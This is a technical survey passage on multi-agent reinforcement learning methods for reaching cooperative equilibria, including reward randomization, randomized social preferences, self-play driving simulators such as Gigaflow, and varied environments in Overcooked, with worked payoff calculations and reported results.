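### Agar.io

Agar.io is an online game in which players steer cells around a dish and grow by eating smaller ones. Cells move more slowly as they grow. Tang and colleagues used a version with two learning agents and small scripted cells that run away. Two agents can surround these cells more easily than one can chase them down, but they have to stay close together. At that distance, the larger agent can eat the smaller one for a big immediate reward.

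In the standard setting, cooperation broke down under plain training. The agents first learned to hunt, and sometimes hunted together. Then one happened to eat the other, the large reward reinforced the attack, and the agents ended up hunting apart. Random network distillation and population training (training several pairs in parallel on the original rewards) found cooperation only occasionally, while reward randomization found it consistently. Fine-tuning then made the selected agents cooperate less often but score higher, because they learned to mix joint hunting with hunting alone.

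The gap was wider in a second setting, which Tang and colleagues call aggressive. RPG scored 8.9 against 3.3 for population training, and neither of the two baselines produced any cooperation. Population training is the most informative comparison because it also makes many attempts and differs mainly in that it does not change the rewards. The averages come from three seeds, which is probably enough to trust a difference of this size, but not to rank weightings with close scores or to estimate how often the method fails.

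### Choosing the features and the range

The number of reward weights largely determines whether the search is practical. Suppose a good outcome requires each weight to fall in the favourable half of its range. With three weights, one draw in eight succeeds, so 35 draws give a 99% chance of at least one success. With ten weights, one draw in 1,024 succeeds, and a 99% chance takes about 4,700 draws. The driving reward described earlier has many terms, so it would be poorly suited to this method unless the operator varied only two or three of their weights.

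Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the range of weights matters only through the signs and relative sizes it allows. It should be wide enough for the weight on the feature that deters cooperation to fall to zero or change sign. Tang and colleagues used a C_max of 5 in Monster-Hunt, equal to the largest reward in the original game. Staying near the original values would defeat the purpose. If the stag hunt's loss varied only between −8 and −12, 98% of random starts would still lead to hare even with the most favourable draw. Using known signs is a safer way to narrow the search, since there is little point in training agents that lose reward for an event that is certainly desirable.

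Many draws also turn out to be redundant. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, sampled weights in the same way for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup. They wanted a varied set of training partners for an adaptive agent, and found that many weightings led to nearly the same policy. Their remedy is to count how often each policy triggers each event and measure the variety of a set S as

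ED(S) = Σ over pairs i, j in S of Σₖ cₖ |ECₖ(i) − ECₖ(j)|

where ECₖ(i) is the average number of times event k happens with policy i, and cₖ puts rare and common events on the same scale. Starting from one policy, they repeatedly add whichever remaining policy raises this total most. They drew 36 weightings and kept 18 policies. Someone using RPG can apply the same measure more simply. If the first ten pairs all have similar event counts, the range is probably too narrow or the features are the wrong ones.

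Yu and colleagues also give an example where new seeds did not produce variety. They trained a pool of policies on the game's own reward in a kitchen where the tomatoes were far away, and every policy cooked only onion soup. Cooking tomatoes takes longer, so that reward gives an agent no incentive to learn it. Yu and colleagues needed different rewards to get a policy that preferred tomatoes.

They list two limitations that apply equally to RPG: someone who knows the game has to choose the events, and training takes a lot of computation. They trained each policy for 100 million steps, so 36 weightings take 3.6 billion steps before any filtering. The operator also needs a simulator that reports each event separately, which rules out systems that provide only a final score.

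### Choosing how to score the pairs

In RPG, the designer chooses the selection score. The total payoff is a natural choice when the agents' interests mostly agree, but it ignores how the payoff is split. A pair whose members earn 6 and 0 has a higher total than a pair earning 2.9 each. A designer who prefers the second pair should use the lower of the two payoffs as the score or penalize inequality.

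Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If ten pairs are equally good, the best of their measured scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. The operator should measure the winner again on new episodes before reporting its result or comparing it with a baseline.

A high score with the training partner is weak evidence of how well an agent will do when the partner makes mistakes. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tests this in a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid, with agents that differ in how strongly they avoid risk. The less cautious agents learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 as a team, while the most cautious learned to hunt hare and earned about 20. When the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters lost a much larger share of their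 reward than the hare hunters did.

Stag can be the better choice even if mistakes take a larger proportion of its payoff, because it starts from a higher payoff. In the stag hunt with the −10 loss, suppose the partner makes the wrong choice with probability δ. A stag hunter then averages 4 − 14δ with a partner who means to hunt stag, and a hare hunter averages 1 + 2δ with a partner who means to hunt hare. Stag has the higher average until δ reaches 3/16, or about 19%. An operator who expects more mistakes than that should include them in the selection score, and may find that the safe equilibrium is the right one to deploy.

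### Where the method fits, and what has followed it

Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners that explore tend to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one with the higher average reward when the partner is equally likely to choose either action. In the stag hunt, this is hunting hare, which yields an average of 2 against such a partner, compared with −3 for hunting stag. Earlier researchers tried starting agents with optimistic estimates or making them lenient about low rewards caused by a partner's early mistakes. Garrido-Merchán argues that these methods select an equilibrium and should not count as improvements in learning, a description that also fits reward randomization.

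An operator can therefore use RPG only when the original game has a good equilibrium to select. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, fine-tuning would turn cooperators back into defectors. In a zero-sum game, every pair's payoffs add up to zero, so the operator can't use the total to choose between pairs.

Zhou and colleagues' Reward-Switching Policy Optimization is an alternative when the good equilibrium exists but the reward doesn't divide neatly into features. It trains policies one after another in the original game. After each episode, it checks how likely the earlier policies would have been to take the same actions. If the episode is unlikely enough under all of them, the agents learn from the ordinary reward. Otherwise they receive only a bonus for behaving differently from those policies. The method found all four kinds of equilibrium in Monster-Hunt, and in Escalation it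 reached full cooperation on its second policy.

Reward switching is general, but it trains policies one at a time, and the operator must decide how different each new policy has to be. When Zhou and colleagues gave a bonus only for unfamiliar actions, the method did not find the chase in Monster-Hunt. It succeeded only when they also rewarded outcomes that the earlier policies had not produced. Knowledge of the game still helps when it is available. An evolutionary search that used the number of joint steps to describe behaviour found ten equilibria in Escalation, compared with an average of 7.7 for reward switching.

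Recent work has mostly borrowed parts of RPG instead of repeating its experiments. *VS-Bench* (2025) uses Monster-Hunt to test models that process both images and text, but does not vary the rewards. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trains a population under each of several reward functions, along with an agent that learns to respond well to that population. It then combines these agents by letting them vote on every action. The aim is to work with unfamiliar partners, so keeping only the highest-scoring pair would lose useful variety.

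*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives evidence that searching for variety can also improve the best result, though only for single agents. Its method trains eight policies at once and pushes them to behave differently from one another. In the submarine game Seaquest, every policy trained independently patrolled near the sea floor. In four of five seeds, the best policy trained with the new method operated just below the surface and outscored all the independently trained policies. The method needs no list of reward features, but the experiment does not show whether it would work when two agents have to change their behaviour together.

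Shcherbinin and colleagues try to reach the better equilibrium without a population. They study an update that accounts for how an agent's behaviour will affect what its partner learns. They prove that agents using this update are more likely to enter the better equilibrium's basin of attraction than agents using ordinary policy gradient, provided the agents' interests near that equilibrium meet an alignment condition. Their guarantee concerns the learning rule, so an operator could in principle use such an update inside each of RPG's perturbed games.

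## Drawing new reward weights for each agent in every episode

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents keep cooperating after the original payoffs return only if they have also learned to punish defection. An agent has no reason to learn this unless some of its partners defect and others cooperate, and a group of selfish learners doesn't provide that mixture. Baker creates it with a method called randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), which draws new weights at the start of each episode for how much each agent's reward depends on the others' payoffs, and tells the agents only roughly what those weights are.

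### How the agents share rewards

At the start of an episode, RUSP splits the agents into groups, choosing uniformly among the possible combinations of group sizes. Three agents can form one group of three, a pair and a single agent, or three single agents, each with probability 1/3. Within a group, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every member's payoff, including its own, and divides these numbers by their sum so that they add up to 1. The results form a matrix T, in which Tᵢⱼ is the weight of agent j's payoff in agent i's training reward.

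Suppose agents A and B form a pair and C is alone. A draws weights of 0.9 for its own payoff and 0.3 for B's, which become 0.75 and 0.25 when divided by their sum. B draws 0.2 for A's payoff and 0.3 for its own, which become 0.4 and 0.6. C counts only its own payoff, with a weight of 1.

| Training reward of | Weight on A's payoff | Weight on B's payoff | Weight on C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
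| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B now play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. If A cooperates and B defects, A gets −2 and B gets 4, so their training rewards are:

- A: 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 4 = −0.5
- B: 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.6

B would have done better by cooperating, because mutual cooperation still gives each of them 2. But if B cooperates, A does better by defecting, which gives it 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−2) = 2.5 instead of 2.

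Let s be the weight an agent puts on its own payoff, with 1 − s on its partner's. When the partner cooperates, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 6s − 2. When the partner defects, cooperating yields 4 − 6s and defecting yields 0. In both cases, cooperating is better if s is below 2/3 and defecting is better if s is above 2/3.

An agent in a pair draws a weight below 2/3 three times out of four. In a two-agent game the agents form a pair in half of the episodes, so each agent gains by cooperating in a single round in 3/8 of episodes and by defecting in the other 5/8. Every agent therefore meets both partners who gain by cooperating and partners who gain by defecting throughout training.

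### Why the agents are uncertain

If the agents could read T exactly, they could work out what to do without watching each other. RUSP therefore gives agent k only a noisy reading of each entry:

T̃ᵢⱼᵏ ~ N(Tᵢⱼ, Σᵢⱼᵏ), with Σᵢⱼᵏ ~ U[0, σ_max]

The reading is a random number centred on the true weight, and Σ sets how far off it is likely to be. When Σ is near 0, the reading is almost exact. When Σ is 0.8 and the true weight is 0.25, the reading could easily be −0.5 or 1, so the agent learns very little from it. RUSP draws Σ separately for every agent and every entry, and shows each agent its own values of Σ. One agent may therefore know that it belongs to a pair while its partner does not.

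A simplified case shows how this can lead to reciprocity. Suppose B knows T exactly and chooses the action that maximizes its reward in a single round, while A knows nothing about T. If B cooperates, the two must be a pair, because an agent on its own would defect. A's weight on its own payoff is then 1/2 on average, which is below 2/3, so A should cooperate. If B defects, there is an 80% chance that the agents are on their own. A's average weight is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9, so A should defect. A's best rule is therefore to copy B, which is tit-for-tat.

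Once many agents copy their partners, even an agent that knows it has no teammates has a reason to cooperate, because its partners will defect if it does. Baker cites a related result from economics by Kreps and colleagues, who showed in 1982 that players often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length if they think their opponent might be playing tit-for-tat or might like cooperating.

For the tests, Baker removes all sharing and noise, so that T has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The agents can see from their inputs that none of them has a stake in another's payoff. If they still cooperate, it is because of how they have learned to respond to each other.

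Training on changing rewards also makes it harder for the critic to estimate values, because the same position can be worth different amounts to different agents. Baker's critic therefore receives the true matrix, every agent's noisy readings and every agent's noise levels. The policy never receives this information, and the critic is needed only during training.

### What the agents learned in the prisoner's dilemma

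Baker trained each version ten times. Training games ended at random, after ten rounds on average. Test games lasted exactly ten rounds, but the agents could not know this in advance. Unlike the selfish agents, RUSP agents cooperated with each other, and they learned to do so sooner when σ_max was higher. They also defected more often against a script that always defects than against one that always cooperates, so they had learned to punish defection.

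Baker then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Training condition | Behaviour under the original payoffs |
|---|---|
| No sharing | Everyone defects |
| Random sharing, with separate noise levels and readings for each agent | Agents cooperate and punish defectors |
| Random sharing, with the same noise levels and readings for both agents | Everyone defects |
| Random sharing, with the same noise levels but separate readings | Agents cooperate, but often keep cooperating with a constant defector |
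| Equal sharing within groups and no noise | Reciprocity never appears |

Noise alone was not enough. When both agents have the same readings of T, neither can learn anything new about it by watching the other. Reciprocity was strongest when one agent could be much better informed than the other.

The equal-sharing result comes from an experiment that varied the distribution of the random numbers. When every number is close to 1, dividing by the sum gives the members of a group almost equal shares. Each agent in a pair then has a weight of about 1/2 on its own payoff and should cooperate, while an agent outside any group should defect. Without noise, agents can tell from their inputs which case applies, so they probably never needed to look at what their partners did. The test puts them in the case where they learned to defect.

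In that experiment, Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator. This is a weak test for a ten-round game. A policy can pass it and still be worth exploiting, so an operator should look at the policy's payoffs against both scripted opponents.

During training, each agent also had a 10% chance of being an earlier version of the policy, picked from anywhere in the run. This made reciprocity much more stable, possibly because the older versions still defected and gave the current agents a reason to keep punishing. Changing the rewards therefore accounts for only part of the result, and may not produce the same behaviour without the old opponents.

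Baker also reports informally that the agents usually performed better when their inputs at test time showed the highest noise level, even though the readings were exact and nobody shared rewards. Few training episodes have every noise level close to zero, so the standard test is unfamiliar to the agents. It's also possible that being unsure about a partner makes them more willing to cooperate. An operator could try both inputs before choosing one.

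### Reputations and teams

Cooperation can also rest on reputation, when agents treat others according to how they behaved towards third parties. Baker tested this with three agents, two of which played at a time while all three could see the moves. In one test, the agent under study sat out until the last round, then faced a scripted player it had only watched play others. RUSP agents usually cooperated if that player had always cooperated and defected if it had always defected. Neither selfish agents nor agents trained on random sharing without noise learned to do this.

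A harder test was whether an agent could remember a good partner. The agent first played several rounds with another RUSP agent. That partner then played a constant defector, and finally the first agent played both of them. In some training runs, it cooperated up to 60% more with its former partner than with the defector. The results were far from perfect, but they improved a great deal when old policies appeared more often in training. Baker later allowed negative weights, which reward an agent for another's losses, and found that reputations emerged much more reliably.

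In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents try to pair up. In each round, an agent picks another agent or sits out. Two agents who pick each other get 2 each. If the choice isn't mutual, the agent who made it loses 2 and the one it picked gets 1. When everyone picks at random, a choice earns 2 one time in four and loses 2 otherwise, an average of −1, so early in training agents learn to sit out before they can discover the value of a lasting partner. Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing. RUSP agents paired up and mostly stayed together for the whole episode, even though a new partner could tempt an agent away. Teams were less stable when Baker gave every agent a stake in every other agent's reward instead of dividing them into separate groups.

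Oasis is a physical simulation in which three agents need food to survive and can attack each other, but there is only enough food for two. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive and loses 100 if it dies. Deaths among selfish agents were spread fairly evenly. RUSP agents died less often and earned more overall, but with σ_max at 1, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent, because the other two had formed an alliance and kept it away from the food. Random sharing helped the agents cooperate within a team but did not make the outcome fair. An operator who cares about the third agent would have to account for its welfare in the original reward or the selection score.

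The Oasis teams were also weaker than they could have been. When Baker assigned a fixed team of two, its members controlled the food more consistently and earned more reward, so the agents' learning had limited the teams. Training was also slow, at about 3.8 million episodes per 1,000 iterations.

Noise did not always help. Cleanup and Harvest are grid games about shared resources. In Cleanup, someone has to clear waste from a river before apples will grow. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so agents who pick too many destroy the supply. In both games, RUSP agents earned far more together than selfish agents and about as much as agents trained with earlier methods, but they did equally well without noise. An operator with a similar problem can try random sharing with exact readings first, since it is simpler. All of these experiments used few agents, and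 Baker expects that each agent would find it harder to learn how its own actions affected the reward in larger groups.

The number of agents also affects how often they practise the original game. RUSP chooses the no-sharing arrangement in half of episodes with two agents, one in seven with five, and one in 42 with ten. The operator may want to include this arrangement more often for larger groups.

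### Preferences that stay fixed

Other researchers had already given agents a stake in each other's payoffs. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee et al., 2020) kept these preferences fixed within a population, whereas RUSP draws new ones in every episode. Baker writes that earlier work of this kind showed that prosocial agents can raise a population's total payoff, but did not show reciprocity emerging.

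If an agent has the same preferences throughout training, they become part of its learned behaviour, and the operator can't switch them off to see how it would play the original game. A RUSP agent receives its preferences as an input, so the operator can set the sharing to zero. It also trains with many different preferences. An agent in a population with fixed preferences can still meet varied partners, but it only learns to act on one set of preferences.

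### Thousands of traffic worlds and one network

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) also redraws rewards every episode, but for driving and on a far larger scale. It trains a single network to control every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in its simulator, Gigaflow. Each driver's own reward puts different weights on collisions, lane position, comfort, red lights and other terms, but the agents don't share payoffs.

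Each driver draws its weights at the start of an episode. For a collision at speed v, in metres per second, the penalty is

α + 0.1v, with α ~ U(0, 3)

A collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 1 from the most careless driver's reward and 4 from the most careful driver's, while reaching a destination adds 1. Other draws of the weights produce drivers that run red lights, and a few that may drive against the traffic.

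The network receives its own driver's weights among 12 reward parameters. It also receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, but not their weights or destinations. A driver approaching a junction can't tell how much weight a driver coming from the side gives to obeying the red light. It has to judge from the other car's movements and leave room for error. Since the same network controls the careless drivers, it learns from both sides of these encounters.

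Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. The reported cost is under $5 per million kilometres, so the run costs less than $8,000. The policy and its critic have only about three million parameters each.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the network on three outside benchmarks: CARLA, which uses long routes with hand-designed hazards, and nuPlan and Waymax, which start from short recordings of real traffic. The network beat the previous best result on all three without training on any of them, although the earlier systems were specialists. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The system's own developers reviewed the collisions. They attributed all 15 in nuPlan to errors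 in the starting positions or sensor data, pedestrians who did not react, or other drivers running red lights, and they considered five of those in Waymax avoidable and the network's fault. Both totals are low even if no collisions are excluded on the basis of this review.

The network averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in a self-play test, where copies of it drove every vehicle with cautious reward weights and less noise than in training. The outside benchmarks are better evidence of how the network drives among unfamiliar vehicles, because other programs or recordings control the traffic.

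### How much the random weights contribute

It is unclear how much random reward weights contributed to Gigaflow's success, because the training also varied the maps, vehicle sizes, handling and traffic lights. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked suddenly for no reason. The learning algorithm also mattered. It discards experience that would barely change the network, usually about 80% of the total. In a smaller experiment, a version that kept all its experience failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

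A partial replication suggests that random weights aren't sufficient. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained drivers with similar random rewards on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their Transformer network scored 29, 17 and 23 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, compared with 93, 99 and 92 for Gigaflow. It had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow and only 57 years of driving experience, but some of the gap also came from the rewards. Drivers learned to avoid the red-light penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane, which the simulated stop line didn't reach. Redrawing the weights can't close this loophole, because the penalty measures the wrong thing for every driver, whatever its weights.

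Results with fixed rewards, by contrast, suggest that varied traffic is needed. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained drivers by self-play with fixed reward weights for 100 billion steps. The drivers almost never caused collisions with traffic controlled by policies like their own. They caused at least ten times as many with simple rule-based cars, which mostly follow their lane and keep a safe distance, and more training did not steadily improve this. On a set of difficult scenarios, drivers trained on a basic reward scored 59 out of 100 among policies like their own, 45 among the rule-based cars and 37 among replayed human drivers.

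Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's reward conditioning with narrowing this gap. That is plausible, but their main comparison tests drivers trained with fixed weights, and Gigaflow differs from those drivers in many other ways. Training two networks on the same maps for the same time, one with random reward weights and one with fixed ones, and scoring both in unfamiliar traffic would isolate the effect of conditioning. The comparison by Marvi and colleagues described earlier found that conditioning worsened performance on the original task, but it did not test how well drivers cope with unfamiliar traffic.

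*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on Gigaflow's design. It also draws weights for each road user in every episode, but gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians different reward terms and ways of moving. On a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recordings, SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619. When all road users had the same rewards and physics, SHRED's score dropped to 0.604. Random weights therefore may not produce realistic variety if the rewards are badly chosen. For example, randomly varying how much a pedestrian prefers the centre of a lane does not make it behave like a pedestrian.

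### Who should see the weights

An agent normally needs to see its own weights. If it can't, and nothing else it observes depends on them, training reduces to a single fixed reward, because the reward is a weighted sum:

E[w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ] = E[w₁]φ₁ + … + E[wₙ]φₙ

The policy can only do well on average, so it learns to act as if it had the average weights. With Gigaflow's range for collisions, every driver would behave as if α were 1.5. The random weights would make the updates noisier without producing careful and careless drivers.

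By the same calculation, if two RUSP agents had no information about T, the average weight on an agent's own payoff would be 1 in the half of episodes without sharing and 1/2 in the rest, or 3/4 overall. That is above the threshold of 2/3, so defecting would still be the better choice in any single round.

Each agent's weights should usually be at least partly hidden from the others. If a driver could see that an approaching car had a low weight on red lights, it could rely on that number and never learn to predict from the car's movements whether it will stop. It would then be unable to make that prediction in real traffic, where no such number exists. For the same reason, weights should differ between agents. If everyone in an episode had the same weights, each agent could infer the others' motives from the weights in its own input.

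Baker's noisy readings fall between these two extremes and suit games in which the agents need to discover whether they are on the same side. In Gigaflow, each agent knows its own weights exactly but not the other agents' weights. This arrangement, which Chang and colleagues also use, is simpler and suits agents that always know their own aims but meet strangers.

### Choosing the range and distribution

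The range each weight is drawn from determines which motives the agents will encounter. Gigaflow's collision weight can fall to 0, so its careful drivers get plenty of practice with reckless ones. Chang and colleagues draw the corresponding weight from 2 to 4 for vehicles, 1 to 3 for cyclists and 0.5 to 2 for pedestrians. No vehicle in their traffic is indifferent to collisions, which may be more realistic but gives less practice with dangerous drivers. The operator should decide whether the finished system is meant for realistic traffic or for handling dangerous drivers.

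A wide range of weights can also produce less variety in behaviour than expected. Sisask and colleagues drew the weight for leaving the road between 0 and 1, but found that drivers with any weight above 0.25 left the road about equally often, so three-quarters of the draws made almost no difference to how often they did so. A pilot run that records how often each event happens at different weights would show this.

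When a weight can vary by a factor of 100, a uniform draw rarely produces small values. In the Tartu system, the weight on lane position runs from 0.000025 to 0.0025, and a uniform draw would give only about 9% of drivers a value below 0.00025. Sisask and colleagues instead take half of their draws from below 0.00025 and half from above it, so about half of the drivers give little weight to their lane position.

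*Pictura* (2026), another driving system modelled on Gigaflow, redraws most of its reward weights for each agent in every episode but keeps two fixed. For pedestrians, it uses only the reward for reaching a goal and the penalty for collisions. Fixing a weight makes sense when nobody will need to change it and varying it would not produce behaviour that other agents should be ready for.

The distribution should also cover the setting the operator will use at the end. Sisask and colleagues tested their drivers with all six weights for the main penalties and lane rewards at their maximum. Fewer than one draw in a million puts all six in the top tenth of their ranges. A network can often interpolate between weightings it has seen, so this rarity may do little harm, but the operator can avoid the risk by using the intended setting in a fixed share of episodes. RUSP similarly leaves out reward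 sharing in half of all two-agent games.

All of these choices take experiments. Distelzweig and colleagues observe that reward conditioning still leaves the designer with reward design work, because they have to search for a good distribution of weights instead of a single good set. Testing a new distribution requires another training run, whereas the operator can try different weights on a trained network by changing its input. It is therefore better to start with a range that is somewhat too wide than to discover after training that the preferred setting lies outside it.

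## Varying maps, physics and starting conditions

Agents that always train in the same world can settle on habits that depend on its details. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game on a five-by-five grid. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides, with two green squares equally far from both. The agents lose 1 point per step and get 3 points per step while they stand on different green squares. One training run may settle on red going up and blue going down, and another on the reverse, so agents from different runs can head for the same square.

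If the positions of the squares and agents change at the start of every episode, the convention "red goes up" fails during training. The layout also gives the agents a better way to choose squares. Each step is penalised, so an agent that is closer to a square has a reason to go there, and an unfamiliar partner can work this out too. The reward stays the same throughout, so the operator can still predict behaviour from a single objective.

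Variation removes only the habits that depend on what varies. Jha and colleagues also tried a version with two pink squares, in which the agents earn the reward on different squares of the same colour. The convention "go to pink" works wherever the squares are, so moving them doesn't discourage it. On a scale where 1 is the highest conceivable score, cross-play on an unfamiliar map fell from 0.931 with one colour to 0.404 with two. Jha and colleagues don't establish the cause, but colour conventions would explain the drop.

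### Drawing environments at random

The simplest procedure, called domain randomization, draws new environment parameters for each episode from a fixed distribution. Combined with self-play, it trains one policy π to maximize

J(π) = average over environments m of S(π, π, m)

where S(π, π, m) is the total payoff when π controls both agents in environment m. In the green-squares game, Jha and colleagues left the original map out of training and used it as a test. A perfect pair spends three steps reaching the squares and then earns 2 per step for 97 steps, which gives 191 out of 200, or 0.955. The agents' 0.931 with strangers is only about 2.5% lower.

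The same researchers then moved to Overcooked, the soup-cooking game. Earlier studies had usually used five hand-made kitchens. The new generator keeps only the walls of one of these kitchens. It puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point where the cooks can reach them, then adds a second set on any free walls. If a barrier divides the kitchen, one cook starts on each side. The generator rotates half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and discards any that match a test kitchen. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The simulator runs 10 million steps a minute, so training for 3 billion steps takes about five hours on one GPU.

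Jha and colleagues compared training on varied kitchens with two methods that keep the kitchen fixed and vary the partner. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a collection of partners saved at different stages of learning, and E3T makes the training partner partly random. On the five original kitchens, the agents trained on varied kitchens had the best average cross-play score, even though only the other methods' agents had trained on those five. On 100 new kitchens, both of the other methods scored zero.

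The results with people were more mixed. Eighty participants played in the two hardest original kitchens. The agents trained in varied kitchens outscored fictitious co-play but not E3T, which had trained in those two kitchens. Participants still preferred the agents from varied kitchens to E3T's, rating them more adaptable and less frustrating. These agents also bumped into people less often. They may have scored lower than E3T's partly because they adapted to people who were playing badly. E3T would still be the better choice if the kitchen never changes and the number of soups matters most.

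This only works if the network has memory. Without it, agents in the green-squares game never reached a positive reward in 300 million steps, probably because they couldn't use a partner's earlier moves to predict where it was going.

Varying the environment is also not always enough. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents in a foraging game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained with moving goals handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied environments and varied partners. Moving the goals does not stop agents from relying on "always meet at goal A", because that rule, like "go to pink", works wherever the goals are.

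To get the varied partners, Zhang and colleagues trained six self-play agents on varied environments and saved each at an early, middle and late stage. They then trained a new agent with these frozen partners, again on varied environments. In Overcooked, the new agent outscored Jha and colleagues' method in cross-play and with 73 human participants. Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variation by making the partner partly random, but their score on the original kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. Zhang and colleagues used competent partners with different habits, which may be easier to learn from than random moves. They also trained their network to predict the next state of the game, and removing this task clearly lowered its cross-play score.

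Operators who can't edit their simulator can still vary the environment by blocking some of the game's states during training. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* to create virtual environments, which expose agents to a range of imperfect partners without changing the real environment. They report better coordination with unfamiliar partners, including people.

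### Varying the physics and hiding it

Agents can also come to depend on exact physics. If a 10-degree steering command always turns the car by the same amount, a driving agent can learn sequences of commands that work perfectly in its own simulator and never learn to correct an error.

Sisask and colleagues had this problem when they moved their Tartu drivers to CARLA, where steering and acceleration respond in more complicated ways. The drivers steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. To fix this, they gave each training vehicle a steering gain and an acceleration gain, both drawn between 0.9 and 1.1, and multiplied its commands by them. A 10-degree steering command could then act like anything from 9 to 11 degrees. The policy didn't receive the gains as input, so it had to adjust its commands based on how the car moved.

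A hidden steering gain, unlike a hidden reward weight, affects what the agent observes, because it changes where the car goes. Even a policy without memory can respond, since a car that has turned too little appears at the wrong angle a tenth of a second later. Gigaflow also varied how vehicles handled, but showed each driver the values for its own car. Showing the values works if the operator can measure them on the finished system, which Sisask and colleagues could not do in CARLA.

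They base this finding on their experience developing the system and give no scores with and without the gains. They also introduced both gains together, so it is unclear whether varying the steering alone would have been enough. But the test is easy to repeat, and an operator whose agents fail in a second simulator should try it before changing the rewards.

### How many maps are enough

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured the effect of training on more maps. Each map comes from a nine-second recording of real traffic and supplies the roads, the vehicles' starting positions and their destinations. They trained drivers by self-play for 20 billion steps on between 10 and 50,000 of these maps. Drivers received a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road.

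For the test, Cornelisse and colleagues chose 200 unseen scenes in which vehicles' paths crossed most often, and ran each one ten times. The policy drove one car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The score is the share of runs in which the car reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road.

| Training maps | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
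|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.312 | 0.425 |
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.722 |
| 1,000 | 0.868 | 0.897 |
| 10,000 | 0.891 | 0.926 |
| 50,000 | 0.908 | 0.931 |

Most of the benefit came from the first thousand maps. Going from 100 to 1,000 maps cut the failure rate from 40% to 13%, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 only cut it to 11%. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 raised the score by 0.017, which is less than two standard errors. The evidence for this gain is even weaker than that suggests, because the reported errors match a calculation that treats all 2,000 runs as independent, although they cover only 200 scenes. The rate of collisions caused by the car also rose from 4.1% to 4.9%, so the extra 40,000 maps may have made no difference on these scenes.

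The right-hand column uses human driving as a reference policy. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a network to imitate 200 recordings of nine seconds each, which add up to 30 minutes. They then froze it and added a penalty to self-play for departing from it:

0.075 × KL(human imitator, current policy)

With 1,000 maps, adding the human data raised the score slightly more than adding another 9,000 maps did. With 10,000 maps and the human data, the score was higher than with self-play alone on 50,000 maps. But human data can't replace varied maps. With only ten maps, drivers still failed more than half the time, even though the imitator had learned from 200 other scenes.

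The benefit of human data also depends on the surrounding traffic. Among simple rule-based cars, drivers trained on 50,000 maps scored 0.893 without human data and 0.890 with it. The data seems to teach drivers how people behave on the road as much as general skill, so agents that will never meet people may not need it.

Each of these maps also has its own starting positions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more roads from that of more starting positions. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) get many scenes from each real map by randomly adding parked cars, construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians, and by varying vehicle sizes and handling in each episode. Their policies drove well in unfamiliar cities and learned to keep left where traffic does. The researchers also changed the rewards and other settings, so the result doesn't show how few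 maps would be enough with this much variety on each.

### Choosing environments by regret

Random sampling wastes time on levels that are already easy, where a level is one particular setting of the environment parameters. Regret-based design instead looks for levels where the agent could do much better. For a level θ, where U is the expected return and π* the best possible policy,

regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

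Suppose a designer has three levels to choose from.

| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Maze | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Room with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

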